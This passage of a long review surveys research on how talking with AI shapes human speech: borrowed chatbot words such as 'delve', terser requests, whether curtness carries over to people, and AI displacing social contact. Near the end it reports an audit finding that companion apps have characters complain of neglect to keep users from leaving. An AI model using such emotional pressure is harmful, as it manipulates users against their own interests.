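Many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, so Anderson and colleagues don't claim that ChatGPT caused the rise. "Align" may have become more common because people on technology podcasts now talk about aligning AI with human values. Yakura's team has better evidence about the cause because its method accounts for earlier trends.

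The changes are small in absolute terms. In the podcasts that Anderson's team studied, "delve" went from about 3 uses per million words to about 4. At those rates, someone who speaks 15,000 words a day would go from saying it roughly once every three weeks to roughly once every two, a change that a friend would be unlikely to notice.

### Does a short chat change what people say?

The podcasts can't show whether the speakers had used ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment to test whether one short exchange with a chatbot affects the words people choose.

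Researchers recruited 496 people, nearly all native English speakers, to play a picture game. In each of 12 rounds, a chatbot described one of six pictures in writing and the player had to pick it out. The player then described the same picture aloud. The researchers had secretly made the chatbot use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup", "fix" and "repair", or "glossy" and "shiny". They randomly chose which word each player would see, and each chosen word appeared four times.

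During the game, players used the chatbot's word 61% of the time, the other word 17% of the time, and sometimes neither. They then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles. Afterwards, with the chatbot gone, they described pictures they had never seen and still used its word 58% of the time, against 23% for the other. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people, or 3%, had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

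Four encounters with an ordinary word were enough to change what people said a few minutes later. It is less certain that this is entrenchment. The players were describing the new pictures for an imaginary person who would play the same game later, and they may have kept using the game's words for that reason. A test a week later, in a conversation about something else, would distinguish between the two explanations. The players already knew both words in each pair, so nobody learned a new word.

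Yakura and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their podcasts are all in English, and podcast hosts and guests are not typical speakers. Their main estimates cover the first 18 months, when most people who used a chatbot used ChatGPT. Since then, people have divided their time among many models that tend to use different words, which makes it harder to trace a word to its source. ChatGPT may also have affected some of the comparison words, although the researchers chose ones it doesn't overuse. The experiment lasted a single session.

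### Reading AI without using it

People who never open a chatbot may still pick up its words by reading what it has written for others. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used software to estimate whether AI wrote or heavily edited nearly half a million English-language webpages from 2021 to 2026. In July 2026, the software flagged 10% of a random sample of 10,000 pages. It flagged more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release.

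Detectors make mistakes, but this study's results from before ChatGPT give a rough idea of how many. In January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, the same software flagged about 1% of pages on .com sites. By 2026 it flagged about 9%, and false alarms at the earlier rate can't explain so large an increase. On .edu and .gov sites, the share in 2026 was still only about 1%. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, notes that pages behind a paywall or login are probably under-represented, and much of what people read each day is on such pages.

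Bestvater's team also counted some well-known features of AI prose on pages published since ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and 2026, a set of typical AI words rose from 12 to 26 per 10,000 words, with most of the increase in the first year. Em dashes roughly doubled, mainly from 2025, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled, though they remain rare. These counts include pages that AI wrote, so they measure what readers see and can't show that human writers have changed.

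A study at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia tested how reading AI-written text affects people's own writing. *Linguists say ChatGPT is now influencing how humans write and speak* (Klebanov, 2025) reports that participants' Facebook Marketplace listings averaged 33 characters, about the length of "Grey sofa, good condition, £50". After participants had seen listings written by ChatGPT, their own averaged 87 characters. The study had not been peer reviewed by June 2025. A long listing by a person might have had the same effect, since people often take an example as a guide to how much to write. Even so, these participants changed how they wrote without asking AI for help, and counts of single words would miss this change in length.

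Yakura and colleagues simulated how far such influence could spread, using a network of people who copy each other's words and one source that never changes its own. When the source was connected to many people, its word spread much further than when it was an ordinary member of the network, and reached people who had no direct contact with it. Television presenters have long been in a similar position, but AI also holds private conversations with millions of people.

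### The case that language is becoming more uniform

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) gives the broadest argument that AI is making language more uniform. Language models learn which patterns are common in their training text and tend to reproduce them at the expense of rare ones. Training on human ratings reduces the variety further. A few models now serve an enormous number of people, who adopt some of the phrasing. Their writing then becomes training text for later models, and the cycle repeats. The style that spreads also favors that of well-off, educated, English-speaking people, because the training text over-represents them.

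One finding they cite shows what could be lost. When AI polishes people's posts and essays, it becomes harder to predict the writer's age, gender, politics or personality from the text. Doctors might lose something too, since dropped words and repetition can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease, and AI would tidy them away. (Sourati and colleagues extend the argument to opinions and reasoning as well.)

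The article is an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, according to the University of Southern California's own account, Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*. It uses other people's research to support a position that is more balanced than its title suggests. Sourati and colleagues accept that a common standard makes it easier for people to work together and can reduce prejudice against non-standard dialects. They also note that there are no long-term studies of heavy users yet.

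Most of their evidence concerns text that AI wrote or edited. If a thousand people have the same chatbot polish their cover letters, the letters will look alike, but the people may still talk as differently from one another as they did before. The same problem affects a University of Southern California study described in Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), which found that the variety of writing styles in scientific journals, local news and social media fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Some of the writers had presumably pasted in AI text. Sourati and colleagues' 2025 preprint does mention one finding about speech, which is that people soften their accents when talking to voice assistants, though perhaps only so that the device understands them.

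Published writing hasn't become more uniform everywhere. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers, a field where one would expect heavy use of AI. The papers' vocabulary became more varied after ChatGPT's release, and their sentence rhythm did not become more regular. Different papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT, but this overlap had returned to its historical level by 2026. The prose also became denser and harder to read. That trend began before any of the authors could have used a chatbot, but Kosch and colleagues think AI accelerated it.

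AI's favourite words spiked in papers at the CHI conference around 2024, while the papers' overall vocabulary was getting wider. This shows that a rise in certain words is poor evidence that language is becoming more uniform in general. One conference can't settle whether it is, particularly one that has grown so much and covers ever more subjects.

### More alike, but less articulate?

Suppose everyone in an office starts saying "let's delve into the figures" instead of "let's look at the figures". Their emails become harder to tell apart, but their clients understand them as well as before. Articulateness depends on whether the listener grasps what the speaker means, so people can sound more alike without becoming less articulate. Shared words may even help people understand each other, as they did for the pair with the "scary rodent".

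On average, people seem to have added AI's favourite words to their vocabulary without dropping others, at least in the first few years. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT underuses did not decline in speech as its favourites rose, and Anderson's team found that synonyms of AI's favourites held steady. Borrowing could have done harm if the new words had pushed out better ones, since someone who says "delve" whether they mean skimming a report, auditing it or arguing with it has lost some precision.

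A more likely harm is that people's speech becomes too formal. Most of the words ChatGPT favours suit a report better than a chat, and "comprehend" is a worse choice than "understand" when speaking to a six-year-old or to someone with little English. An articulate speaker adjusts to the listener, and a word that comes to mind automatically can get in the way. Longer descriptions could cause the same problem. An 87-character listing probably gives a buyer more information than a 33-character one, but someone who picked up the AI describers' habits in the basket game would keep giving full descriptions to a partner who already knew what "scary rodent" meant. Those models didn't shorten their descriptions even though they had access to the earlier rounds. ChatGPT's tendency to repeat a user's nouns therefore isn't the same as adjusting to what the user already knows.

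None of this research tested how well listeners understood people who had borrowed AI's words. Yakura's picture game would suit such a test, because new players could listen to the recorded descriptions and try to pick the right picture. If people who had talked to the chatbot were as easy to understand as people who had talked to another person, there would be much less reason to worry that talking with AI makes people less articulate.

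### New words for language learners

People speaking a second language can learn new words by borrowing them from AI. Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues studied 78 university students of German in Belgium and the United States in *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026). Each student played spot-the-difference in German twice, once with a classmate and once with a voice AI. To see which words the students had picked up, the researchers compared what each student said in each game with how that student had described a picture alone beforehand.

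The students picked up more words and grammatical patterns from the AI than from their classmates. This was partly because the AI talked more, but the difference in grammar remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The AI's sentences were also more regular, while the classmates were still learning German and had mistakes and gaps in their speech, so a fluent speaker would have been a tougher comparison.

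But the students also spoke for a smaller share of the time and took fewer turns, even though the researchers had told the AI to keep its turns to a sentence or two. Scheinberg and colleagues treat the borrowing as short-term reuse and don't claim that the students would remember the words later.

Something similar may be happening among scientists. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) suggests that some authors, especially in countries where English isn't the main language, now use words such as "underscore" because they have learned them from AI or from other papers. If so, they are choosing the words themselves, and their written English vocabulary has grown. Their English might also lose some local character. According to Klebanov, a Cornell study found that AI may be making Indian English speakers' writing sound more American.

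### Dropping words once they are known as AI's

"Delve" was popular only briefly. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in the abstracts of scientific preprints after March and April 2024, when researchers publicly identified them as signs of AI. Anderson and colleagues found that "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in early 2025 in abstracts on PubMed, a database of medical research. In podcasts, the word peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT.

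In written work, part of this decline probably comes from newer models using "delve" less often. The odds of finding the word in scientific abstracts revised by GPT-3.5 were about 380 times as high as in the originals. For abstracts revised by GPT-4o, they were 40 times as high, and GPT-5 uses the word less than human authors do.

That explanation works less well for speech. If people were only encountering "delve" less often, their use of it would probably return to its old rate, not fall below it. Reading AI text that lacks a word also doesn't seem to make people say it less, since the words ChatGPT underuses held steady in podcasts. More likely, many speakers now avoid "delve" on purpose because they don't want to sound like a chatbot. The size of the drop is uncertain because it is measured against a projection from pre-2023 data, which is less reliable by 2026.

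This reversal makes it hard to describe the borrowing as a loss of ability, because people who had forgotten how to say "look into" could not have gone back to it within a year or two. But people can only avoid AI's words if they know which ones they are. Newspapers and social media made "delve" notorious, while "boast" and "showcase" attracted less attention and their use stayed elevated. In the picture game, nobody had warned the players, and almost all of them missed the pattern.

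Avoiding a word has drawbacks too, since "meticulous" is sometimes the right word. Yakura and colleagues expect the stigma to affect non-native speakers especially, because listeners may take an AI-sounding word as a sign of poor skill or careless use of AI. Such judgements are often unfair. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* calculates that a reviewer who treats one of these words as evidence of AI use almost always has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. For example, a Brazilian engineer who picked up "underscore" from the papers she reads may come under suspicion, while an American colleague who has heard the jokes about "delve" may already have switched to "dig into".

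## Whether curt habits with machines spread to people

Besides copying AI's words, people might pick up curt habits from using it. A chatbot answers "summarise this" as readily as "would you mind summarising this?", so users lose nothing by dropping the courtesies. The fear is that someone who gives a machine orders many times a day will start speaking to colleagues and children the same way.

Before chatbots became popular, parents and journalists worried that smart speakers were teaching children to be domineering (Wen, Hanson and colleagues, *Fresh Start*, 2023). Amazon responded by giving its voice assistant, Alexa, an optional mode that encourages children to say "please" and "thank you".

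People's habits with AI can make them curter with each other only if they are curter with AI than with people and that curtness carries over. Researchers can use chat logs to see how people address AI, but to test carryover they have to follow the same people from a conversation with a machine to one with a person.

### How people soften a request

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's politeness theory (1987) explains courtesy in terms of "face", the standing that people want to keep in front of others. People want others to think well of them (positive face) and want to be free to do as they choose (negative face). A request threatens the listener's freedom because it presses them to do something for the speaker, so speakers usually soften it.

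Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How to Do Things with Prompts*, give three ways of making the same request:

| Request | How it works | What the listener can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn the music down." | Names the action as an order | Obey or openly refuse |
| "Could you turn the music down?" | Asks whether the listener is able to, though both know what the speaker wants | Say no without much awkwardness |
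| "The music is too loud." | States a fact and leaves the listener to work out the request | Turn it down as if it were their own idea |

Linguists call the second and third versions indirect. Wen and colleagues point out that sentences that begin with "please" tend to be less polite, because what follows is usually a command, as in "Please move your car."

Šekrst and Karlić argue that softening a request to a chatbot serves no social purpose, because a chatbot has no social image to protect. Softening may have a small practical benefit, though. They cite a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, which found that rude prompts could make language models perform worse, but very respectful prompts didn't always make them perform better.

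### How people address AI

The most direct comparison comes from customer service. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Zhang and Yu, who work at Amazon, compared customer messages to human agents with customer messages to an AI assistant. An AI model scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to people scored 14.5% higher for politeness and formality and 5.3% higher for grammar. If messages to the AI averaged 3.0 for politeness, messages to people would have averaged about 3.4.

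Zhang and Yu found no reliable difference between messages to people and messages to the AI in how informative, clear or emotional they were. Their made-up example of the terse style, "paris next month. flights hotels?", is impolite but includes most of what a travel agent needs to know. Customers seem to have explained their problems equally well to both, but put less effort into manners and grammar when writing to the AI.

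These were ordinary customer conversations, so the people who reached a human agent may have had different problems from those who reached the AI. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that Zhang and Yu describe, makes that explanation less likely. In a chat service where a bot and human staff worked together, customers who knew a person was involved wrote longer messages with more complex sentences, mainly because they cared what impression they made.

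People also seem to have become less courteous to chatbots as they got used to them. Šekrst and Karlić sampled 1,000 English prompts from 2023 and 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had chosen to make public. AI models labelled the prompts and the researchers checked the labels. Almost all the prompts were requests, and the table shows the share of requests that took each form.

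| Form of request | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Command ("Translate the song.") | 34% | 28% |
| Question seeking information ("Who wrote this song?") | 32% | 31% |
| Statement ("I need this song translated.") | 18% | 20% |
| Question asking for a task ("Can you translate this song?") | 8% | 5% |
| Fragment ("translate song") | 4% | 9% |
| Pasted text with no instruction | 4% | 8% |
| *Any form, with a courtesy such as "please" or "thanks"* | *16%* | *11%* |

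"Can you" questions and courtesies have declined, which fits the idea that people are getting curter, but commands have declined too, which doesn't fit the idea that they are getting bossier. The bigger change is that people say less. Fragments and bare pasted text together rose from 8% of requests to 17%, and among requests for a task, the share that named the task fell from 63% to 48%. Someone who would once have typed "translate this to English" may now type "to English", because the chatbot can infer the rest.

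Many more people used ChatGPT in 2025 than in 2023, so Šekrst and Karlić can't tell whether individual users became terser or newcomers were terser from the start. People may also be more likely to share conversations that are funny or went well. A preliminary sample from an online community of ChatGPT enthusiasts showed the opposite trends, perhaps because its members swap advice on writing long, explicit prompts.

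A much larger set of conversations probably makes people seem ruder than they are. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026 on the website of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. An AI model classed 81.5% of users as blunt, 11.6% as neutral, 5.6% as polite, 0.9% as rude and 0.4% as deferential (excessively apologetic).

"Blunt" here covers any request with no softening and no acknowledgement of the AI's answers, such as "fix the formula in column C". Neutral users also leave out the usual courtesies, so the two groups are hard to tell apart. It is safer to say that about 6% of users were noticeably courteous and fewer than 1% were hostile. Shao's team couldn't check the labels because, to protect privacy, they never saw the conversations. They also had no conversations between people for comparison. Messages between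 flatmates, or between cooks during a lunch rush, might be mostly blunt too.

In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) analysed 15,881 conversations between people and ChatGPT and 10,784 between two people. The human pairs discussed set topics with reading material to hand, while the ChatGPT users could ask for anything, so comparing their levels of courtesy directly would be unfair. Mitiaeva and Xiao instead compared the two sides within each conversation. Users softened what they wrote very slightly more than ChatGPT did, while ChatGPT used much more emotional language. Both differences were tiny in conversations between two people.

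This lopsidedness matters because people normally teach each other manners by responding in kind. Mitiaeva and Xiao cite research by Culpeper and Tantucci (2021) suggesting that speakers feel obliged to match each other's politeness, and that a conversation can turn into a quarrel when one doesn't. Someone who sends a colleague a brusque email may get a frosty reply and be more careful next time. A chatbot usually answers a brusque prompt in a friendly way, so the user has no reason to change.

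People also seem to become less polite to AI over a single session, and to do so faster than they do with each other. Mitiaeva and Xiao cite this finding from *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik and colleagues, 2025). *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 1,684 participants in mid-2024. Along with the Amazon comparison, this is the best evidence that people are curter with AI than with each other. For most people, though, being curt means leaving out "please", and very few are abusive.

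### A separate way of speaking to machines

People who are curt with AI may still be courteous with each other if they keep a separate register for machines, just as parents use a sing-song voice with their babies but not with other adults. If habits depend on the situation in this way, giving a chatbot short commands does little to weaken the habit of being polite to colleagues.

Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, contrast this idea with a rival theory called "computers are social actors". According to this theory, when a machine seems human, people automatically apply the social rules they use with each other. If so, people would have one set of habits for both, and a change in how they treat machines could easily affect how they treat people.

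Cohn's team had 68 adults and 49 children aged 7 to 12 read short sentences over a video call, such as "The word is seed", once to a human experimenter and once to Alexa. Both listeners followed the same script, which included a staged mishearing of one sentence in six. Adults and children spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch to Alexa than to the human. The children raised their pitch more than the adults did, especially after Alexa appeared to mishear them, probably because voice assistants often misunderstand children.

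Roughly half of each age group thought Alexa seemed at least a little like a real person, but this made no difference to whether they used the machine register overall. The one tentative exception was that, when Alexa had heard them correctly, people who saw it as more human were less inclined to stretch out the sentence when repeating it.

The experiment shows that people as young as seven can switch between a register for machines and one for people within a few minutes. But the machine register helps a listener who has trouble hearing, like the way people talk in a noisy pub, and the participants were reading from a list, so the study couldn't measure courtesy. People may also stop using the machine register as speech recognition improves, and they would then talk to machines more as they talk to people.

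### Teaching children a machine's word

*Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested whether children carry habits from machines over to people by teaching them one they could only have learned from a machine. Twenty-two children aged 5 to 10 chatted with a tablet character controlled by a hidden researcher. The character told each child that it sometimes began to speak very slowly and that saying "bungo" would remind it to speed up. Every child learned to do this.

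Each child then had further conversations in which the other party slowed down without explanation. Nobody mentioned "bungo".

| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the lab | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A researcher the child didn't know | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| A parent, later at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

The children used the word "bungo" differently with different listeners. They said it to the second character in a matter-of-fact way, as if pressing a button. Of the 13 who used it with a parent, 11 turned it into a game. One girl grinned, told her mother "You're not a robot, mama!" and then tried "Bungo?" Several parents said it had become a private joke at home.

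Most children waited politely while the researcher asked questions very slowly. Some smirked, raised their eyebrows or glanced at their parent, so they had probably noticed the slow speech. Only two of the children who had just said "bungo" to a parent also said it to the researcher.

"Bungo" is an invented word and isn't rude in itself, but saying it interrupts the speaker, which is rude to do to a stranger. Most of the children behaved as though they knew that. This counts against the simplest version of the fear, that a child who learns to order a machine about will order everyone about.

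The experiment may also overstate how readily children use a machine's words with their parents, because the parents were imitating the machine, which practically invited the word. But it may understate the risk of curt habits spreading. A child is likely to remember where a word as strange as "bungo" came from, while a bare "play it again" sounds like ordinary English. A child might not notice saying it more often, and so would have less reason to hold it back. The study was also small and lasted one session, with a follow-up at home that relied on parents' reports.

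### Giving orders to a robot and to people

Wen and colleagues studied courtesy in adults. Their 69 participants, mostly students at an engineering university, worked with a humanoid robot called Pepper and two human teammates working for the researchers. For each of ten food orders, the participant had to get Pepper to tell the kitchen what to cook, then get one of the teammates to deliver it. The on-screen instructions didn't suggest any particular wording for these requests.

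Pepper responded only to a wake word, a fixed phrase that makes a device start listening. The researchers gave each participant one of three wake words, then measured how that person spoke to the robot and to the teammates.

| Wake word | Requests to the robot that were indirect | Requests to teammates that included "please" |
|---|---|---|
| "Excuse me Pepper" | 74% | 29% |
| "Hey Pepper" | 68% | 14% |
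| "Pepper please" | 27% | 46% |

The polite-sounding wake word "Pepper please" made people blunter with the robot. It leads naturally into a command, such as "tell the kitchen to make a cheeseburger", while "Hey Pepper" leaves room for a full question. But the people who had to say "Pepper please" were not blunter with their teammates, as would be expected if bluntness carried over. In all three groups, between 74% and 86% of requests to teammates were indirect, and the results were nearly five times as likely if the wake word made no difference to these requests as if it made one.

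Saying "please" to a robot may have carried over to people. Participants who had to say it to the robot used it with their teammates about three times as often as those who said "Hey Pepper". The evidence for this is moderate when comparing those two groups and weak across all three groups. It looks more like people reusing a word they had just said, as players did with the chatbot's synonyms in Yakura's picture game, than becoming more considerate.

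The interactions lasted only five to seven minutes, and longer ones might have had more effect. The experiment also had no group that dealt only with people, so while it can show whether one wake word leads to more courtesy than another, it can't show whether talking to a robot makes people curter.

Wen's team did find carryover in an earlier version of the experiment, run online through text chat. The share of indirect requests to human teammates varied from 6% to 44% depending on the wake word. Wen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference between the experiments. People typing into a chat window may have doubted that their "human" teammates were human and treated everyone as part of the software. Or being in the same room may make nearly everyone polite, whatever they have just said to a robot.

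A limited search found no study since 2025 that measured whether habits formed with chatbots carry over to people. Such a study would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could randomly assign office workers to write to a chatbot either in fragments or in full, courteous sentences for a month. With permission, they could then compare the messages each worker sent colleagues before and after that month, and ask the colleagues whether they had noticed a change.

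### When the two registers might mix

The online result is a reason to look for carryover in written messages first. Someone at work may ask a chatbot for a summary and, seconds later, ask a colleague for a file, using the same keyboard and a similar-looking window. Only the name at the top of the colleague's window reminds them that they are writing to a person, a much weaker reminder than sitting across a dinner table from someone.

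Young children are a harder case than adults because they are still learning the polite register. They can probably switch registers already, since according to Hiniker and colleagues, children as young as two speak differently to a parent than to an unfamiliar adult. But parents have to prompt a four-year-old with "what's the magic word?" over and over, and if half of the child's requests go to a machine that never gives that prompt, the child gets fewer reminders. Neither Hiniker's study nor Cohn's included four-year-olds, as their youngest participants were five and seven.

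Heavy use could also matter, and a few minutes with a robot can't show how it affects someone who sends a hundred prompts a day and speaks to a handful of people. That much practice might make short commands come to mind first, even in conversation with people, just as the words AI uses often may become easier to retrieve. But people who spend all day with toddlers or dogs don't usually forget how to talk to adults. Heavy users may even keep the two ways of talking more separate, since they have had more practice at switching.

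If AI sounded human, people would have a weaker cue for when to switch between how they talk to machines and how they talk to people. But they would probably also be more polite to the AI, and so have less curtness to carry over to people. *No Universal Courtesy* describes an experiment with 25 people in which those who spoke to ChatGPT used more polite language than those who typed, and thought it seemed more conscious. The worst case would be an AI that seems human and users who are used to being curt with it anyway. The decline in courtesy over a session suggests this could happen.

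If bad manners can spread from machines to people, good manners should too. Hiniker and colleagues propose that voice assistants could teach children useful phrases, such as "What I'm hearing you say is...", for parents to build on at home. Wen's results suggest that a device can get people to say "please" more easily than it can get them to be considerate. Correcting adults is riskier. According to *No Universal Courtesy*, gracious corrections from a voice assistant made users more polite, but people who felt judged resisted them.

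### The theory that people become more like robots

Ozturkcan and colleagues proposed a broader theory, "robotoid humanness", in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026, with customer-service robots and chatbots in mind. Nield (2026) explains their argument in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*. Companies design these systems to imitate human speech and emotion. People instinctively mirror whoever they are dealing with, so they imitate the machine in return. They also learn which ways of speaking get a good response, and gradually drop the quirks that the system handles badly. After enough of these exchanges, they may also come to see themselves differently.

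The theory is untested, since Ozturkcan and colleagues ran no experiments and followed nobody over time. Parts of it are plausible. Blevins found that people pick up a chatbot's words about as readily as they pick up each other's, and callers who slowly say "speak to an agent" to an automated phone line are adapting to a machine. But the theory is right only if people also keep up the behaviour after the call ends, and experiments with robots and voice assistants give only mixed support for that.

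The theory's two mechanisms would also push manners in opposite directions. Customer-service AI is consistently courteous, so people who mirrored it would thank each other and apologise too much. If people instead learned only what gets results from it, they would drop the courtesies and speak in keywords. The chat logs look more like the second pattern, at least while people are talking to the machine. To test the theory, Ozturkcan and colleagues will need to say which pattern they expect when the same customers talk to their families.

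## Whether AI takes the place of talk with other people

Even if talking with AI doesn't harm people's vocabulary or manners, it could replace some of their conversations with other people. Researchers call this displacement, and it could happen in two ways.

AI can take up time that would have gone to other people. An hour each evening with a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, can replace time with a flatmate or a phone call home. It doesn't reduce time with others if the person would have spent that hour watching television alone.

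AI can also answer questions that people would otherwise have asked each other. A new employee who couldn't get a spreadsheet to work used to ask the person at the next desk, who would fix the formula and perhaps suggest lunch. Now the employee, who wasn't looking for company anyway, can get the answer from a chatbot in seconds. Because people use chatbots mostly for practical things, the loss of these small exchanges could affect many more people than companion apps do. It could even affect people who never use AI, such as a father who gets less practice at explaining things because his children no longer ring him as often about leaking taps.

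AI may also give people more time for each other. If it saves someone two hours on a report, that person can go home and have dinner with their family.

Researchers can test which is happening by taking AI away from people who use it. If people had been spending the time AI saved them with friends, they should work longer and socialise less without it. If AI had been replacing conversation with other people, they should socialise more.

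### Two weeks without AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran this test on 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026. The researchers included Kraut, who led the 1998 study of early internet users. Every participant used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and was willing to give up AI for $40 a week. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection.

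The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and a comparison group of 319 to do so for one day. They included the one-day break so that fewer people in the comparison group would drop out or shape their answers to please the researchers. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether participants had messaged ChatGPT from another device. Participants filled in longer surveys at intervals, and on most other days they reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising and working.

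The table shows the effects in standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues call them β, but each is the difference in how much the two groups changed, so it can be read like a *d*.

| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Social interactions, from the daily reports | +0.15 | Yes |
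| Time spent socialising, from the daily reports | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew significantly over the two weeks |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Time spent working, from the daily reports | −0.05 | No |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | −0.16 | Yes |

People without AI saw more of each other and felt a little less lonely, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

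These results favour the view that AI displaces time with other people over the view that it frees up time for them. People who lost AI socialised more and did not work longer hours. However, the researchers measured hours, not how much work people finished. Someone with fixed hours may have got less done during the two weeks without AI, and might have had to stay late in the third week to catch up.

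### Lost time or lost questions?

Some participants' accounts suggest that AI might have been getting in the way. At the end, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, and used a language model to sort the answers by theme. About 42% described better interactions, 42% described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed ones.

In 7.7% of the answers, people said they had turned to others for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. This is the most direct evidence that AI replaces questions to people, but it comes from only about 20 participants. A further 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, which fits the idea that AI takes up time. The most common of these explanations, in 18.8% of answers, was that people had sought out more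 interaction, for example by staying longer in conversations, which fits either idea. People may also have forgotten small exchanges, such as a request for a recipe, by the time they were asked.

The amount of time people spent with AI each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell when they gave it up. This also counts against lost time as the main explanation, since the heaviest daily users should then have benefited most. People with older ChatGPT accounts did improve more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes part of people's routines over the years. A person who has asked ChatGPT everything since 2023 may have stopped thinking of colleagues as people to ask, even if each question takes only a minute. However, participants estimated their own daily use, and poor estimates could have hidden a real connection between daily use and improvement.

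### How far to trust the experiment

Participants knew which group they were in. Those who gave up AI for the study and were repeatedly asked how many people they had met could easily guess its purpose. They might then remember more of their conversations, or try to have some. Giving the comparison group a day without AI would reduce this problem only slightly. The researchers tracked AI use directly, but had to rely on participants' own reports of their loneliness and social lives.

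Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the two-week group, probably because people earned an $80 bonus for staying off AI for the full two weeks but only $5.71 for staying off it for one day. If those who left the one-day group were mostly busy people with plenty of friends, the people who stayed would have been lonelier than average, and giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the results for who had dropped out and got similar estimates, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

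The sample may also underrepresent people who can't do their job without AI or who rely on it for emotional support, since they would probably refuse to give it up for $40 a week. About a fifth of the two-week participants who finished used AI at some point, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of giving it up completely.

The effect on loneliness was small. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of about 0.3, but the one they found was a third of that size. When a study has too few people to reliably detect an effect, a statistically significant estimate of it tends to be too high, because an underestimate would not have reached significance.

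It is also unclear why the difference in loneliness lasted. At the follow-up, the two-week group said they were still using AI less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups. Some people may have kept up new habits, such as having lunch with a colleague, or people who had put up with two weeks without AI may have wanted to believe that it had done them good.

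Even with these problems, this study is the best evidence so far on displacement, because established users were randomly assigned and reported on their time with other people. It makes it plausible that ordinary, practical use of AI takes the place of some of that time. Another team should repeat the study with a comparison group that gives up something equally convenient, such as online shopping, for the same two weeks. That would show whether people become more sociable whenever they give up something for a study.

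### A year of using companion apps

Companion apps are a more obvious threat to time with friends, because people use them for some of the same reasons they see friends. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, an app where people chat with characters such as fictional heroes and simulated partners. About a year later, 439 of them answered a second survey.

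At the second survey, people for whom chatbots were a bigger part of everyday life spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), as did people who confided more in chatbots (β = −0.15). People who spent less time with others also had lower well-being. The researchers conclude that companion apps lower well-being partly by replacing time with other people.

The survey can't establish that order of events, because the researchers asked about time spent in person only the second time. Someone who moved to a new town, for example, may have lost touch with friends before turning to Character.AI. After the researchers adjusted for initial well-being and later chatbot use, earlier use had no significant direct link to later well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment website. Those who returned had been less happy at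 the start and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't. Zhang's team applied a statistical correction for these differences, but it can't show what happened to the people who left.

The survey gives better evidence that the habit grows. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely a year later to use them for companionship and to tell them personal things. Someone could therefore start with role play for fun and later take their worries to a chatbot without deciding to replace a friend.

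*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which about a third said they had taken something important or serious to an AI companion instead of a person. The survey doesn't show whether they would have told a person without the AI. For example, a boy who asks a chatbot whether he might be gay may otherwise have asked no one.

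De Freitas also describes how the apps try to keep users from leaving. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional appeals when a user tried to leave, such as having the character complain of neglect. Companies that earn money from time spent on the app have a reason to do this. De Freitas thinks these appeals could make people feel responsible for the AI, so that they give it care they would otherwise have given to a friend or relative, but nobody has tested this yet.

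Zhang and colleagues point out that when a person spends time with an app instead of friends, the friends lose that time too. A woman who stops going to the pub quiz because she prefers her chatbot leaves her team with one fewer player. If enough people did this, even those who wanted company would find less of it.

### Asking people to use a chatbot

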